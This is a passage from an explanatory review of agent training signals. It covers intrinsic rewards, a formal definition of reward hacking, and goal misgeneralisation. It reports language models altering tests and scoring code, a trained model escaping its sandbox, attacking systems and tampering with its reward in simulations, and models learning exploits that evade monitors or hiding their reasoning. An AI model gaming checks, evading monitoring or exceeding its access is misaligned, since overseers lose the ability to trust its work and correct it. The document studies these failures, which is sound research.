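The reward therefore keeps moving to states just beyond the agent's current reach. In a test maze with a danger zone that sends the agent back to the start, random movement would need about 7 × 10²⁷ attempts on average to reach the far corner. The method got there after roughly 40 rounds. Meier and Mujika used three ways of passing on knowledge between rounds, and when they removed any one of them, the agent got stuck after an average of 19 to 29 reward functions.

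Simulated robots learned front flips, running and hopping on one leg without a task reward. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent learned to collect a key, open a door and visit four rooms.

At first, the agent in Montezuma's Revenge learned to lose all its lives. Random actions lose lives easily, and a screen showing fewer lives counts as a new state. Once the counter reached zero, every new state the agent found also had zero lives, so it spent the first 100 to 200 steps of each attempt dying. Meier and Mujika fixed this by cropping the life counter out of the image, which meant deciding, after seeing what the agent did, which differences should count as new.

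### Reward functions that change between generations

A population's survival, rather than novelty, can determine which rewards last. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) simulates creatures that eat plants, reproduce and die while a policy they all share keeps learning. Their reward is a weighted sum of seven components: eating, reproduction, pain, and changes in four kinds of possession.

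When a creature becomes a mother, the algorithm compares the reward she has collected from each component with the amount expected by her age. Her offspring inherits a higher weight and a higher expectation for each component where she collected more than expected, and lower ones where she collected less. Only the weight on pain stays fixed.

This rule alone can make a harmful habit worse, because a mother who collects many coins passes on a stronger reward for collecting them. But creatures that waste less time on coins have more offspring, so lower coin weights spread through the population.

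Bailey tested this with useless coins that initially earned a reward of 0.3 each. The supply of coins then steadily increased. Creatures with fixed rewards spent so much time collecting coins that they starved or failed to reproduce. All 80 populations with fixed rewards died out, including those that kept learning. When the rewards could change, 10 of 12 populations survived a fast increase in coins and 8 of 10 survived a slower one. In the surviving populations, the average reward for a coin fell to about 0.03 or 0.04.

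The method has limits. When the creatures' bodies could also evolve, 9 of 12 populations survived the slower increase, but none of 12 survived the fast one. When coins acted as a poison, 9 of 12 populations survived if the poison was weak and the coins increased slowly, but none of 12 survived if the poison was strong and the coins increased quickly.

In another experiment, creatures that had never encountered coins learned to collect them when the coins provided energy and helped them reproduce, but left them alone when they were useless. They could learn this because the reward function already had a component for coins, with a weight close to zero. Bailey discusses adding new components automatically but doesn't implement this.

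### Expected prediction error as the objective

Gershman proposes a general rule for choosing goals, based on the temporal-difference error δ from the opening section. For each possible goal g, the agent gets a reward of 1 for being in the goal state and 0 elsewhere. It chooses goals by the discounted sum of the errors it expects along the way:

U(s) = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …] = V(s) − V̂(s)

V is the value the agent's policy achieves for that goal, and V̂ is the agent's estimate of it. The second equality is the averaged form of a result from the opening section, and it requires V̂ to be bounded and held fixed during the calculation.

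Suppose the agent has three possible goals. It has mastered the first (V = V̂ = 0.9) and the second is impossible (V = V̂ = 0), so U = 0 for both. The agent does better on the third than it expects, with V = 0.5 and V̂ = 0.2, so U = 0.3 and it chooses that goal. As V̂ approaches V, U falls toward 0 and the agent has less reason to choose the goal. Unlike in the television example, random outcomes don't keep attracting the agent, because results above and below the average cancel out once it has learned the average.

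Gershman wants a rule for choosing goals to meet five criteria:

- It should lead the agent to cover many goals without cycling among a few.
- It should favour goals within reach and move on once the agent achieves them.
- It should reuse calculations the agent already makes.
- It should be hard to satisfy through self-deception, such as declaring every state wonderful.
- It should not depend on awkward choices about what to include in the state, such as hunger.

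He argues for the first four and only asserts the fifth. He presents no experiment or simulation, and says the framework is not yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm. He shows that the idea fits earlier findings in psychology, for example that people prefer tasks on which they are improving. Those findings make the idea more plausible as an account of human goals, but they don't show that an artificial agent would learn well with it.

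The formula is also hard to apply in practice because the agent doesn't know V. If the agent had a better estimate than V̂, it would normally use that estimate instead. The agent would have to learn to predict which goals will go better than it expects.

The argument about self-deception is also incomplete. Declaring everything wonderful doesn't work, because V̂ rises to match and the errors vanish. But an agent could keep V̂ too low by learning slowly. Gershman answers that this would reduce the value it achieves, which matters in a second version of his objective that mixes value with expected error:

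αV + (1 − α)U = V − (1 − α)V̂

With α = 0.5 and V = 0.8, an agent with accurate estimates scores 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, while one whose estimate stays at 0 scores 0.8. Accurate estimates would score higher only if the bad estimates cut the agent's actual success by more than half, and nobody has tested whether they would.

### What the designer still chooses

These methods remove the task reward but not the specification problem, because people still make many of the choices that decide what the agent learns. Pathak and colleagues chose features that ignore leaves, Meier and Mujika removed the life counter, and Bailey selected the seven components and fixed the weight on pain. Gershman's rule needs a set of goals to choose from.

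None of these signals contains information about what people want done. A household robot will usually find a vase harder to predict when it shatters than when it stays on the shelf, so curiosity would reward it for breaking vases until it could predict the pieces. Bailey's creatures learn whatever keeps their population alive, which helps a user only if the user wants the same thing. Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* that an agent deciding everything for itself would be "useless, perhaps even dangerous".

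Defenders of intrinsic rewards can reply that the agent learns general skills first, and people direct how it uses them afterwards. Sigaud and colleagues compare this to guided play, in which a child explores freely while an adult steers. They want agents that choose their own goals but let people influence the choice through ordinary teaching. Their examples are early steps towards this, and they credit none of the agents they review with all the abilities on their checklist.

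Some experimental evidence supports the reply. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on curiosity alone in one maze, then gave it a reward for finding an object in another maze with different walls. It learned faster and scored higher than an agent that started from scratch in the second maze with both the curiosity reward and the reward for finding the object.

Meier and Mujika let a simulated humanoid learn 50 skills, then used the environment's ordinary reward to find the best one. An agent trained directly on that reward needed about 55 million steps to match that skill. For a simpler two-legged robot, it took only about 340,000 steps. Neither figure includes the practice that produced the skills, so the saving depends on using them for more than one task.

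In both studies, a person still supplied the criterion, but later and in an easier form. Choosing among 50 finished skills requires only a way to score each result, without dense reward terms. For an open-ended task, a person could watch the 50 skills and pick one. This works only if a suitable skill is among them, and training an agent to practise whatever is new to it doesn't specifically direct it toward the skill its user will need.

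## How agents exploit flaws in the training signal

Training strengthens whatever behaviour the signal favours, including behaviour that scores well for the wrong reason. The clearest measurements come from agents trained on scores. Error messages, critiques and corrections have some of the same flaws as scores, and a few of their own.

### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They take a proxy, the true reward and a set of policies that the agent could adopt. The proxy is hackable if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that switching from π to π′ raises the expected proxy return J and lowers the expected true return:

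J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because a robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises its proxy reward from 0 to 1 while its true reward falls from 2 to 1. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, no switch can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, because any switch that raises the proxy reward gains at least one of those rooms and loses at most the kitchen.

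That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans only the kitchen every day, then switches to cleaning only the attic, and only on half of all days. The proxy reward rises from 0 to 0.5, while the true reward falls from 1 to 0.5.

A policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits discounted. Unless two rewards rank all policies in the same order, or one of them gives every policy the same return, some small shift in these frequencies raises one return and lowers the other. An agent that can choose any action probabilities can make that shift. Over all such policies, therefore, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two are equivalent or one is trivial. Skalse and colleagues show that considering only policies close to the best achievable score, or only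 nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help.

Exceptions exist for finite sets of policies, like the cleaning robot's eight fixed plans. The original theorem guaranteed one whenever two policies in the set visit states and actions with different frequencies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition by requiring that the policies' visit frequencies don't all lie on one line. For example, if a set has only two policies and the true reward prefers one of them, any proxy that doesn't tie them is either equivalent to the true reward, because it prefers the same policy, or hackable, because it prefers the other.

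The theorem doesn't predict how often hacking occurs. A proxy is hackable if even one change in behaviour would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to produce that change. The definition also counts behaviour with a low proxy reward and a very high true reward, which an agent would rarely discover. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot solving climate change while learning to wash dishes, which they consider unlikely. They call their definition arguably too strict, and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

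A designer may only need a guarantee about the policy she will use. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the same definition to two policies, the best one for the repaired reward and a reference policy. If they pass the test, the new policy can't score better than the reference on the proxy while scoring worse on the true reward.

The full theorem still matters for anyone who hopes to specify only a narrow task. If the true reward includes everything people care about, a reward for clean dishes alone will be hackable. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to limit the optimisation or the available policies, or use methods that don't optimise a reward. They also advise using a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then testing that policy before anyone uses it.

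### What happens as agents improve

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case of reward hacking in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well an agent raced. Its agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% higher than human players.

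One anecdote can't show when to expect such behaviour. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, therefore wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated environments and trained agents of different sizes on them. The environments were road traffic, the response to COVID, insulin dosing for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. This table shows what happened to the true reward as the agents' networks grew:

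| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Abrupt shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| COVID | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
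| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of financial cost | Yes | No |

Network size was only one measure of capability. In Riverraid, when the proxy put too little weight on smooth movement, the true reward rose at first and then fell with longer training, although the table has a "no" for that proxy. In a traffic test, agents with finer control over their acceleration earned about the same proxy reward but a lower true reward.

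The clearest exploit came from rewarding an agent for high average speed instead of short commuting times. The agent controlled cars that were trying to join a busy road. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. With ten cars on the main road and one waiting to join, a merge that slows all 11 to 27 metres per second gives an average of 27. If the eleventh car stops and the others continue at 30, the average is 300/11, or about 27.3, so the agent earns a higher reward even though one driver never gets to work.

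Two of the five failures are less clear-cut. In the COVID simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions early and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because restrictions without visible illness are politically damaging. The insulin agent reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At the prices they quote, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. Many patients would choose the safer treatment anyway. Both agents optimized the proxy as specified, and the results are bad only if one cares about the political or financial effects it left out.

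Pan and colleagues also checked whether their proxies were poor measures of the true reward. Across 30 attempts by a given policy, the two were positively correlated in most cases, though less so for trained policies than for those from early in training. In their traffic tests, only the speed proxy had a negative correlation. So, as with learned rewards, good agreement between the proxy and the true reward on ordinary behaviour doesn't rule out a bad policy.

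The abrupt shifts make monitoring harder, because performance can look fine until a slightly larger network switches to a different strategy. Pan and colleagues tried to detect these shifts by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Each of the three detectors they tabulated performed close to chance on at least one of the five tasks.

### Language models that exploit their tests

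Exploits by current language models are harder to attribute to misunderstanding than the boat-racing agent's, because these models can usually infer what the user wants, while the boat-racing agent had no concept of a race.

METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes altered the tests or scoring code, or looked for the stored answer that a program would use to check its work. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 did this in 0.7% of attempts on one large set of software tasks. On a second set, in AI research engineering, it did so more than 43 times as often, or in about 30% of attempts. On one task in that set, it did so in every attempt.

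METR suggests that the second set had a higher rate because the model could read the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and drew attention to it. But those tasks may also have been harder, and they used different supporting software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's results for one task, with 20 runs for each prompt. The model planned an exploit in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when the prompt added "Please do not cheat", and 95% when it asked for methods that the task's designer had probably intended. The lowest rate for any prompt was 70%, and with so few runs the differences could easily be chance. When METR showed o3 one of its own plans and asked whether it followed the user's intention, the model answered "no" all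 ten times.

Models earn no reward for their scores in METR's tests, so METR treats the behaviour as evidence of habits learned in training, where similar exploits presumably did earn reward. Some evidence from training supports this. Rogero describes a 2026 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research that tested what o3 did when human instructions conflicted with the grader's preferences. The model strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training went on.

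Later models still exploit tests. Rogero, who writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects several cases from 2026. In METR's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to exploit an early version of a coding benchmark in about 80% of attempts. The software company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to repair real software, and the auditor judged that 63% of the successful repairs came from finding a known solution. That figure depends on the auditor's judgement, and looking up an existing fix is cheating only if the test is meant to measure whether the agent can work one out.

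The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models exploit tests more often, as Pan and colleagues' results might suggest. Rogero reports that Cursor found they generally do, except for GPT models, and that *ImpossibleBench* found the same, except for Claude models, while *SpecBench* found the opposite. A more capable model knows more ways to cheat but can also solve more tasks honestly. That would fit Rogero's report that some models which don't cheat on standard tasks start cheating again on harder versions.

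### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

Learning to exploit coding tests is a larger problem if the effects spread beyond those tests. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether they do. They gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it in real programming environments, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*.

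The model learned to cheat, and Rogero reports that other unwanted behaviour became much more common, including deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human preferences removed this from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A better remedy was inoculation prompting, telling the model during training that exploiting the test is acceptable. The model then learns to exploit tests while following instructions, and presumably has less reason to associate doing so with disobedience. Researchers don't have a good understanding of why this works, and Rogero notes that later research has found gaps in the method.

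The hints may have affected the result. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a case in which models that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone did not become severely misaligned. According to a comment on that post, OpenAI ran some of MacDiarmid and colleagues' tests on one of its own models and found no misaligned behaviour. But successful exploits were very rare in that model's training, so it had little to generalise from.

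Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a larger experiment, run in August 2026, in which the company trained a large model on 80 of its own environments. Models had exploited some of these environments in real training, and reviewers had found that others were exploitable. The researchers then tested the model in scenarios based partly on recent security incidents, using another language model to simulate the results of every action.

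In these simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment and attacked internal and external systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model made no unauthorised attacks before this training. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations.

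The trained model appeared well behaved when a test had no clear grader or no way to gain reward by misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no sign of self-preservation or sabotage of research, so the model seems to have learned to use harmful means to get a high score, rather than to cause harm in general. Ordinary behavioural tests could therefore easily miss this behaviour.

These results show what concentrated exposure to flawed environments can do, which differs from the effect of a few flawed environments in an otherwise sound collection. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that cheating in training is a plausible risk factor for the recent incidents. Anthropic likewise doesn't regard it as the sole cause. When it looked for the origin of one model's biased reasoning in an incident of its own, it found no single root cause in training.

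One of the simulations drew on an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation, apparently to cheat on it. The attack shows how far an agent may go for a score, but it isn't enough to identify the training signal responsible.

### Random mistakes and consistent ones

An automatic checker can pass wrong answers and fail correct ones. If it does so at random, training still pushes in the right direction. Let a be the chance that the checker passes a wrong answer and b the chance that it fails a correct one. A correct answer scores 1 − b on average and a wrong answer scores a, so the difference is

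(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the difference is 0.7 instead of 1. Learning takes more attempts, but correct answers still become more common. The direction reverses only if a + b is more than 1, when the checker accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones.

A checker that always passes one trick is more dangerous, even if the trick is so rare at first that the checker's overall error rate looks tiny. Still, the trick may never become important. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly in 20% of attempts and uses the trick in 1%. If both score 1 and everything else scores 0, they have the same advantage, but the correct solution is 20 times as common, so on average the model's preference for it grows 20 times as fast.

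On a harder problem, the model might succeed in only 0.1% of attempts and still use the trick in 1%. The preference for the trick then grows ten times as fast. With GRPO and groups of eight attempts, about 8% of groups will include the trick and only 0.8% will include a correct answer. If a broken test makes the problem impossible, training can reward only the trick. This fits Anthropic's observation that environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour if they are open to cheating or if a model can't solve them without cheating.

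Flaws in training environments are not rare. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026 and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. The problems included exploitable rewards, broken tasks and incorrect settings, so a model could probably exploit only some of the flagged environments.

Judges also have consistent faults. The weak rubric judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments credited vague or partial answers, and training made such answers more common. Rogero gives an example from OpenAI, which trained a model with a reward for a "nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to give higher scores to responses that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the trained model mentioned them more often. OpenAI then trained further models on that model's outputs, which spread the habit, though none of the models needed to understand the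 scoring to pick it up.

### Whether error signals are harder to exploit

To compare the two signals directly, researchers would train one model twice in the same flawed environments, once on scores and once on error messages or critiques, and count the exploits each time. Pan and colleagues and Anthropic trained their agents on rewards, so their results cover only the first case. The tests of SDPO against GRPO measured how many problems the model solved rather than how many exploits it used. For now, any comparison has to rely largely on reasoning about how each signal works.

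An agent can remove an error message without fixing the fault that caused it. Suppose a program has to process 1,000 records and crashes on the 600th. The agent can correct how the program reads that record, or make the program skip every record that causes an error. Both changes remove the message, and both pass if the tests check only that the program finishes.

The error message may still help, because it affects which change the model tries first. A score can only reinforce a change that has already passed. With self-distillation, the message raises the probability of the responses the model is likely to give after seeing the error. For a model trained on a lot of good code, a proper repair may be more likely than a shortcut. A model that has already learned to take shortcuts would benefit less, since it acts as its own teacher.

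Detailed feedback also reveals what the checker examines. If METR is right that o3 cheated more when it could read the scoring function, a message that names the failed test and the expected output might have a similar effect. An agent could produce that output without solving the problem. The usual protection is to keep some tests out of the feedback. When Hübotter and colleagues did this, SDPO still beat GRPO, so its lead didn't come only from fitting the visible tests. But hidden tests of the same kind can't catch a fault that none of them covers.

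Self-distillation could also spread an exploit faster than training on a score would. If one attempt passes by a trick, like the empty list that passed the sorting test, SDPO may use it to correct the other attempts. GRPO would make the failed attempts less likely, but wouldn't steer them towards the trick in particular.

Correcting every fault that somebody detects looks like a way out, but it changes which faults pay. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of blatant exploits and 10% of subtle ones. An exploit scores 1 if it escapes and −1 if the monitor catches it, while honest work succeeds 30% of the time:

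- A blatant exploit averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.
- Honest work averages 0.3.
- A subtle exploit averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

Training therefore replaces blatant exploits with subtle ones. As with the penalty for lying that Byrnes discussed, a larger penalty works only if detection is likely enough. Here the penalty would have to exceed 6, or 69 if the agent found exploits that the monitor catches 1% of the time. A penalty that large would do a lot of damage whenever the monitor wrongly flagged an honest attempt.

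METR makes this argument about penalties in general and cites some evidence for it. OpenAI found that training against a monitor can lead a model to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't catch. Rogero adds that models may continue to cheat but learn to hide their reasoning in the notes they write while working.

METR's own search shows that exploits are easy to miss. It looked for them in one set of runs by a Claude model, first by inspecting unusually high scores and then by having a language model read the records. The first method found three real exploits and the second found four, but only two of these were the same. The first method therefore missed two of the five known exploits and the second missed one, and both may have missed others.

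Agents can exploit a reward that was meant to correct a fault. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was exploiting a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers and caveats to its answers. The model had also begun to address notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one.

Corrections that supply the right action are harder to exploit in this way. In DAgger, the learner's error falls to zero only when it chooses the action the expert would have chosen, so it gains nothing by interfering with a checker. OpenAI proposed learning from demonstrations as one solution to the CoastRunners problem, since people almost always try to finish the race. Skalse and colleagues also list imitation among the alternatives to optimising a reward.

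But a learner can match the right answers for the wrong reasons. Rogero cites a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, in which a network trained to detect pneumonia from labelled chest scans partly learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia cases than others. This shortcut would have been available even if every label had been correct.

METR suggests repairing the environment when a monitor finds an exploit, instead of punishing the model. A repair removes the reward for that exploit without rewarding the model for hiding it. Anthropic did something similar in February, when it discarded three days of training, returned to a version of the model from before the behaviour appeared, and changed the environments before continuing. This takes far more work than adding a penalty, and it still depends on people to review the monitors' warnings.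 Anthropic later found that its reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

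## How well learned behaviour carries over to new situations

A training signal with no exploitable flaw may not determine what an agent will do in situations that training didn't include. The corridor robot's reward was correct, but because its dock was always at the east end during training, the robot could have learned to drive east instead of learning to find the dock.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

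In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced this mistake in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matches the task exactly. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it at random, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

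Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, such as falling into the first pit, and consider it potentially more dangerous because a capable agent can do more harm pursuing the wrong goal than a clumsy one can by accident.

The problem is hard to see from the raw success rate, because an agent running to the right will hit many coins by chance. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels, which collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of them. A simple baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, and the difference could be because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

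This can happen only if training is varied enough for the agent to acquire real skills and some other goal coincides with the intended one in training but not afterwards. Langosco and colleagues expect the agent to pick up the other goal if it is easier to learn. For example, running right earns full reward in training and doesn't require the agent to recognise a coin.

A little variety in training greatly improved the result. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, and the agent became much more likely to go for it in the test. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it 55% of the time in those levels, running right misses only about 0.9% of the available reward (0.02 × 0.45). *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level taught an agent to find them anywhere.

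Other cases needed more variety in training, or a different kind of variety. In a maze where a mouse had to find cheese in the top right corner, the agent kept relying on the location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large region. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward had never distinguished colour from shape, so the preference for colour came from the training algorithm and the network.

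An agent can also learn to pursue something that was only a means to reward in training. In a third game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward.

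Learning from corrections or error messages doesn't avoid this problem. A supervisor who watched the CoinRun agent in training would have seen it reach every coin, with nothing to correct. Corrections help only if somebody is still watching when the coin moves. (Inverse reward design takes another route by keeping several possible rewards open and planning cautiously on new terrain.)

### A vast space of games

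Designers can vary the levels to help an agent learn the right goal, and they can also vary the goals. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind varied the goals in XLand, a simulated 3D world in which up to three players move around, carry objects and get in each other's way.

People wrote roughly 200 simple tests of the state of the world, such as whether a player is holding the purple sphere or can see an opponent, instead of a reward function for each game. A program combines these tests with "and", "or" and "not" to make a goal, and the player receives a reward of 1 for each step on which its goal is true and 0 otherwise. Hide and seek needs only one test per player. The seeker earns reward while it can see the hider, and the hider earns reward the rest of the time.

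There are more than 10¹⁸ possible goals with three alternatives of three tests each, and more than 10³⁷ two-player games. A grid of nine by nine tiles allows over 10¹⁶ landscape layouts. The agent receives its goal as an input. Because the goal changes independently of the landscape, a fixed habit such as running right earns little reward.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed mix of games failed because most games were too easy or too hard to learn from at any given time. The system therefore tested each candidate game ten times with the agent and ten times with random actions. It kept games in which the agent rarely scored highly but reliably beat random play. It also trained a population of agents in generations, and each new generation started by imitating the best agent from the previous one.

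The final agent earned some reward in every test game that people could solve. The test set, which was kept out of training, contained 1,678 combinations of landscape and game, each with seven different co-players. The agent also handled Capture the Flag, although none of its 700,000 training games was of that kind.

An agent needs only one rewarded step out of 900 to count as earning some reward. Stooke and colleagues describe the agent's behaviour as generally useful rather than optimal for any particular game. For example, it experimented with its surroundings until it recognised that it had reached a rewarding state.

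The space is also narrower than its size suggests. Every game has the same physics, controls and gadgets, with objects in three colours and four shapes. A goal can depend only on the current state, so it can't require a player to do one thing and then another, or to repeat its previous action. None of the 200 tests could measure whether a house suits its village. XLand is therefore good evidence that an agent can generalise across new combinations of familiar parts, but provides little evidence about how it would handle new kinds of part.

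Its successor, AdA, gets several tries at each new task. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), AdA and human players both attempted 30 hand-written tasks that AdA had not trained on. Both improved with more tries, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as fast as the people did. It improved on over 80% of the full task set. AdA was therefore learning from its own attempts at unfamiliar tasks, an ability it acquired by training on rewards that people specified by rule.

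### Examples and rewards in language models

Besides reinforcement learning, developers often use supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model learns to reproduce example answers.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic card game and a visual navigation task, then changed the tasks' rules or appearance. Models trained by reinforcement learning coped with both kinds of change, while fine-tuned models tended to apply the old rules and struggled with the new images. Scoring only the outcome also made the models better at recognising what was in the images. Reinforcement learning still needed some fine-tuning first, because otherwise the model's output format was too unstable.

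The quality and choice of examples may account for part of the apparent difference in generalisation between fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks to the training data for the cause of this gap and proposes filtering the examples to narrow it. It also notes that small models can reason better after fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers than after reinforcement learning.

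Training can also damage abilities a model already had. Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning causes less of this forgetting because, among the policies that solve a new task, it favours those closest to the original model. They measure closeness by KL divergence, which the work on reward models also uses to measure drift.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.2, another correct answer with probability 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. The smallest change that makes it always right keeps the two correct answers in their original proportion, at 2/3 and 1/3. The KL divergence from the original model is then ln(1/0.3), or about 1.20. If the model instead learns to copy an example of the second answer every time, it is also always right, but the divergence is larger, at ln(1/0.1), or about 2.30.

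### Forgetting with denser feedback

In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested SDPO, the self-distillation method that uses error messages and successful attempts to adjust each token. They found that it did not share the advantage of reinforcement learning, even though both methods train on the model's own attempts. Many researchers had attributed the advantage to this kind of training.

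In the first experiment, training a model on mathematics alone raised its accuracy on AIME competition problems from 32.7% to 56.4% with SDPO and to 44.7% with GRPO, which uses only scores. But SDPO lowered accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 62.9% to 58.7%, and on logic puzzles from 81.6% to 74.5%. GRPO lowered each by less than one point.

SDPO mostly helped on tasks that were very similar to the training task or very different from it, and did the most harm on tasks in between. Wang and colleagues suggest that these middle tasks are similar enough to the training task for training to disturb performance on them, but not similar enough to benefit. The choice of training task also matters, since SDPO training on science raised the logic score to 89.8%.

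Wang and colleagues then trained the model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, one after another. SDPO led after each of the first two stages, but by the end its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, close to where it started. Its tool-use score was 9.9%, whereas the original model had scored at least 48.9% on both tool-use tests. GRPO learned more slowly but finished above the original model in every category.

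The performance of one version of SDPO fell almost to zero after the third task. In this version, the self-teacher (the copy of the model that sees the feedback) moved 5% of the way towards the student at each step. If the student learns a bad behaviour, this kind of teacher soon acquires it too and then reinforces it in every token. Refreshing the teacher only every ten steps raised the average score after mathematics training from 65.3% to 71.8%.

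The forgetting fits the argument of "RL's Razor", but not the simpler idea that a model avoids forgetting by training on its own attempts. The model receives feedback on those attempts, but the teacher determines which way the feedback moves it. In the example above, a teacher that has seen only the second answer will pull the model towards that answer, even though the first is just as good. Wang and colleagues prove that a teacher's target can never have a lower KL divergence than the closest policy with the same success rate, and that it usually has a higher one. The two are the same only if the teacher's preferences happen to match that policy's exactly.

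### A teacher that already knows the answer

Self-distillation can also make a model worse at unfamiliar problems of the kind it trained on. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, trace this to how models use words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe". Models that reason at length before answering use these words to mark a step as uncertain, and often then check it or try another approach.

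Kim and colleagues gave a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 100 mathematics problems that it found hard, along with varying amounts of help. They counted how often it used ten words that signal uncertainty:

| Help the model received | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Uncertainty words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
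| An answer the model had written with the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

A model that has seen the solution writes with little uncertainty, and a copy that learns to write the same way can do worse when it has no solution to look at. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 800 correct answers that it had written with the full solution in view, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. When they trained it instead on 800 correct answers written without help, its accuracy was 51.0%. The confident answers were also about a sixth as long, so this comparison alone can't show that the missing expressions of uncertainty caused the drop.

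The same thing happened when the model trained on its own attempts. GRPO raised AIME accuracy slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%, while SDPO with full solutions reduced it by about 40%. Removing the reasoning from the solution made the drop smaller but didn't eliminate it.

To test the cause, Kim and colleagues trained a model with GRPO but penalised the ten words even in correct answers. The answers became shorter and less accurate, though the drop was smaller than with SDPO. This is fairly good evidence that suppressing doubt contributes to the problem, but there may be other causes, and the list of ten words may have missed some expressions of doubt.

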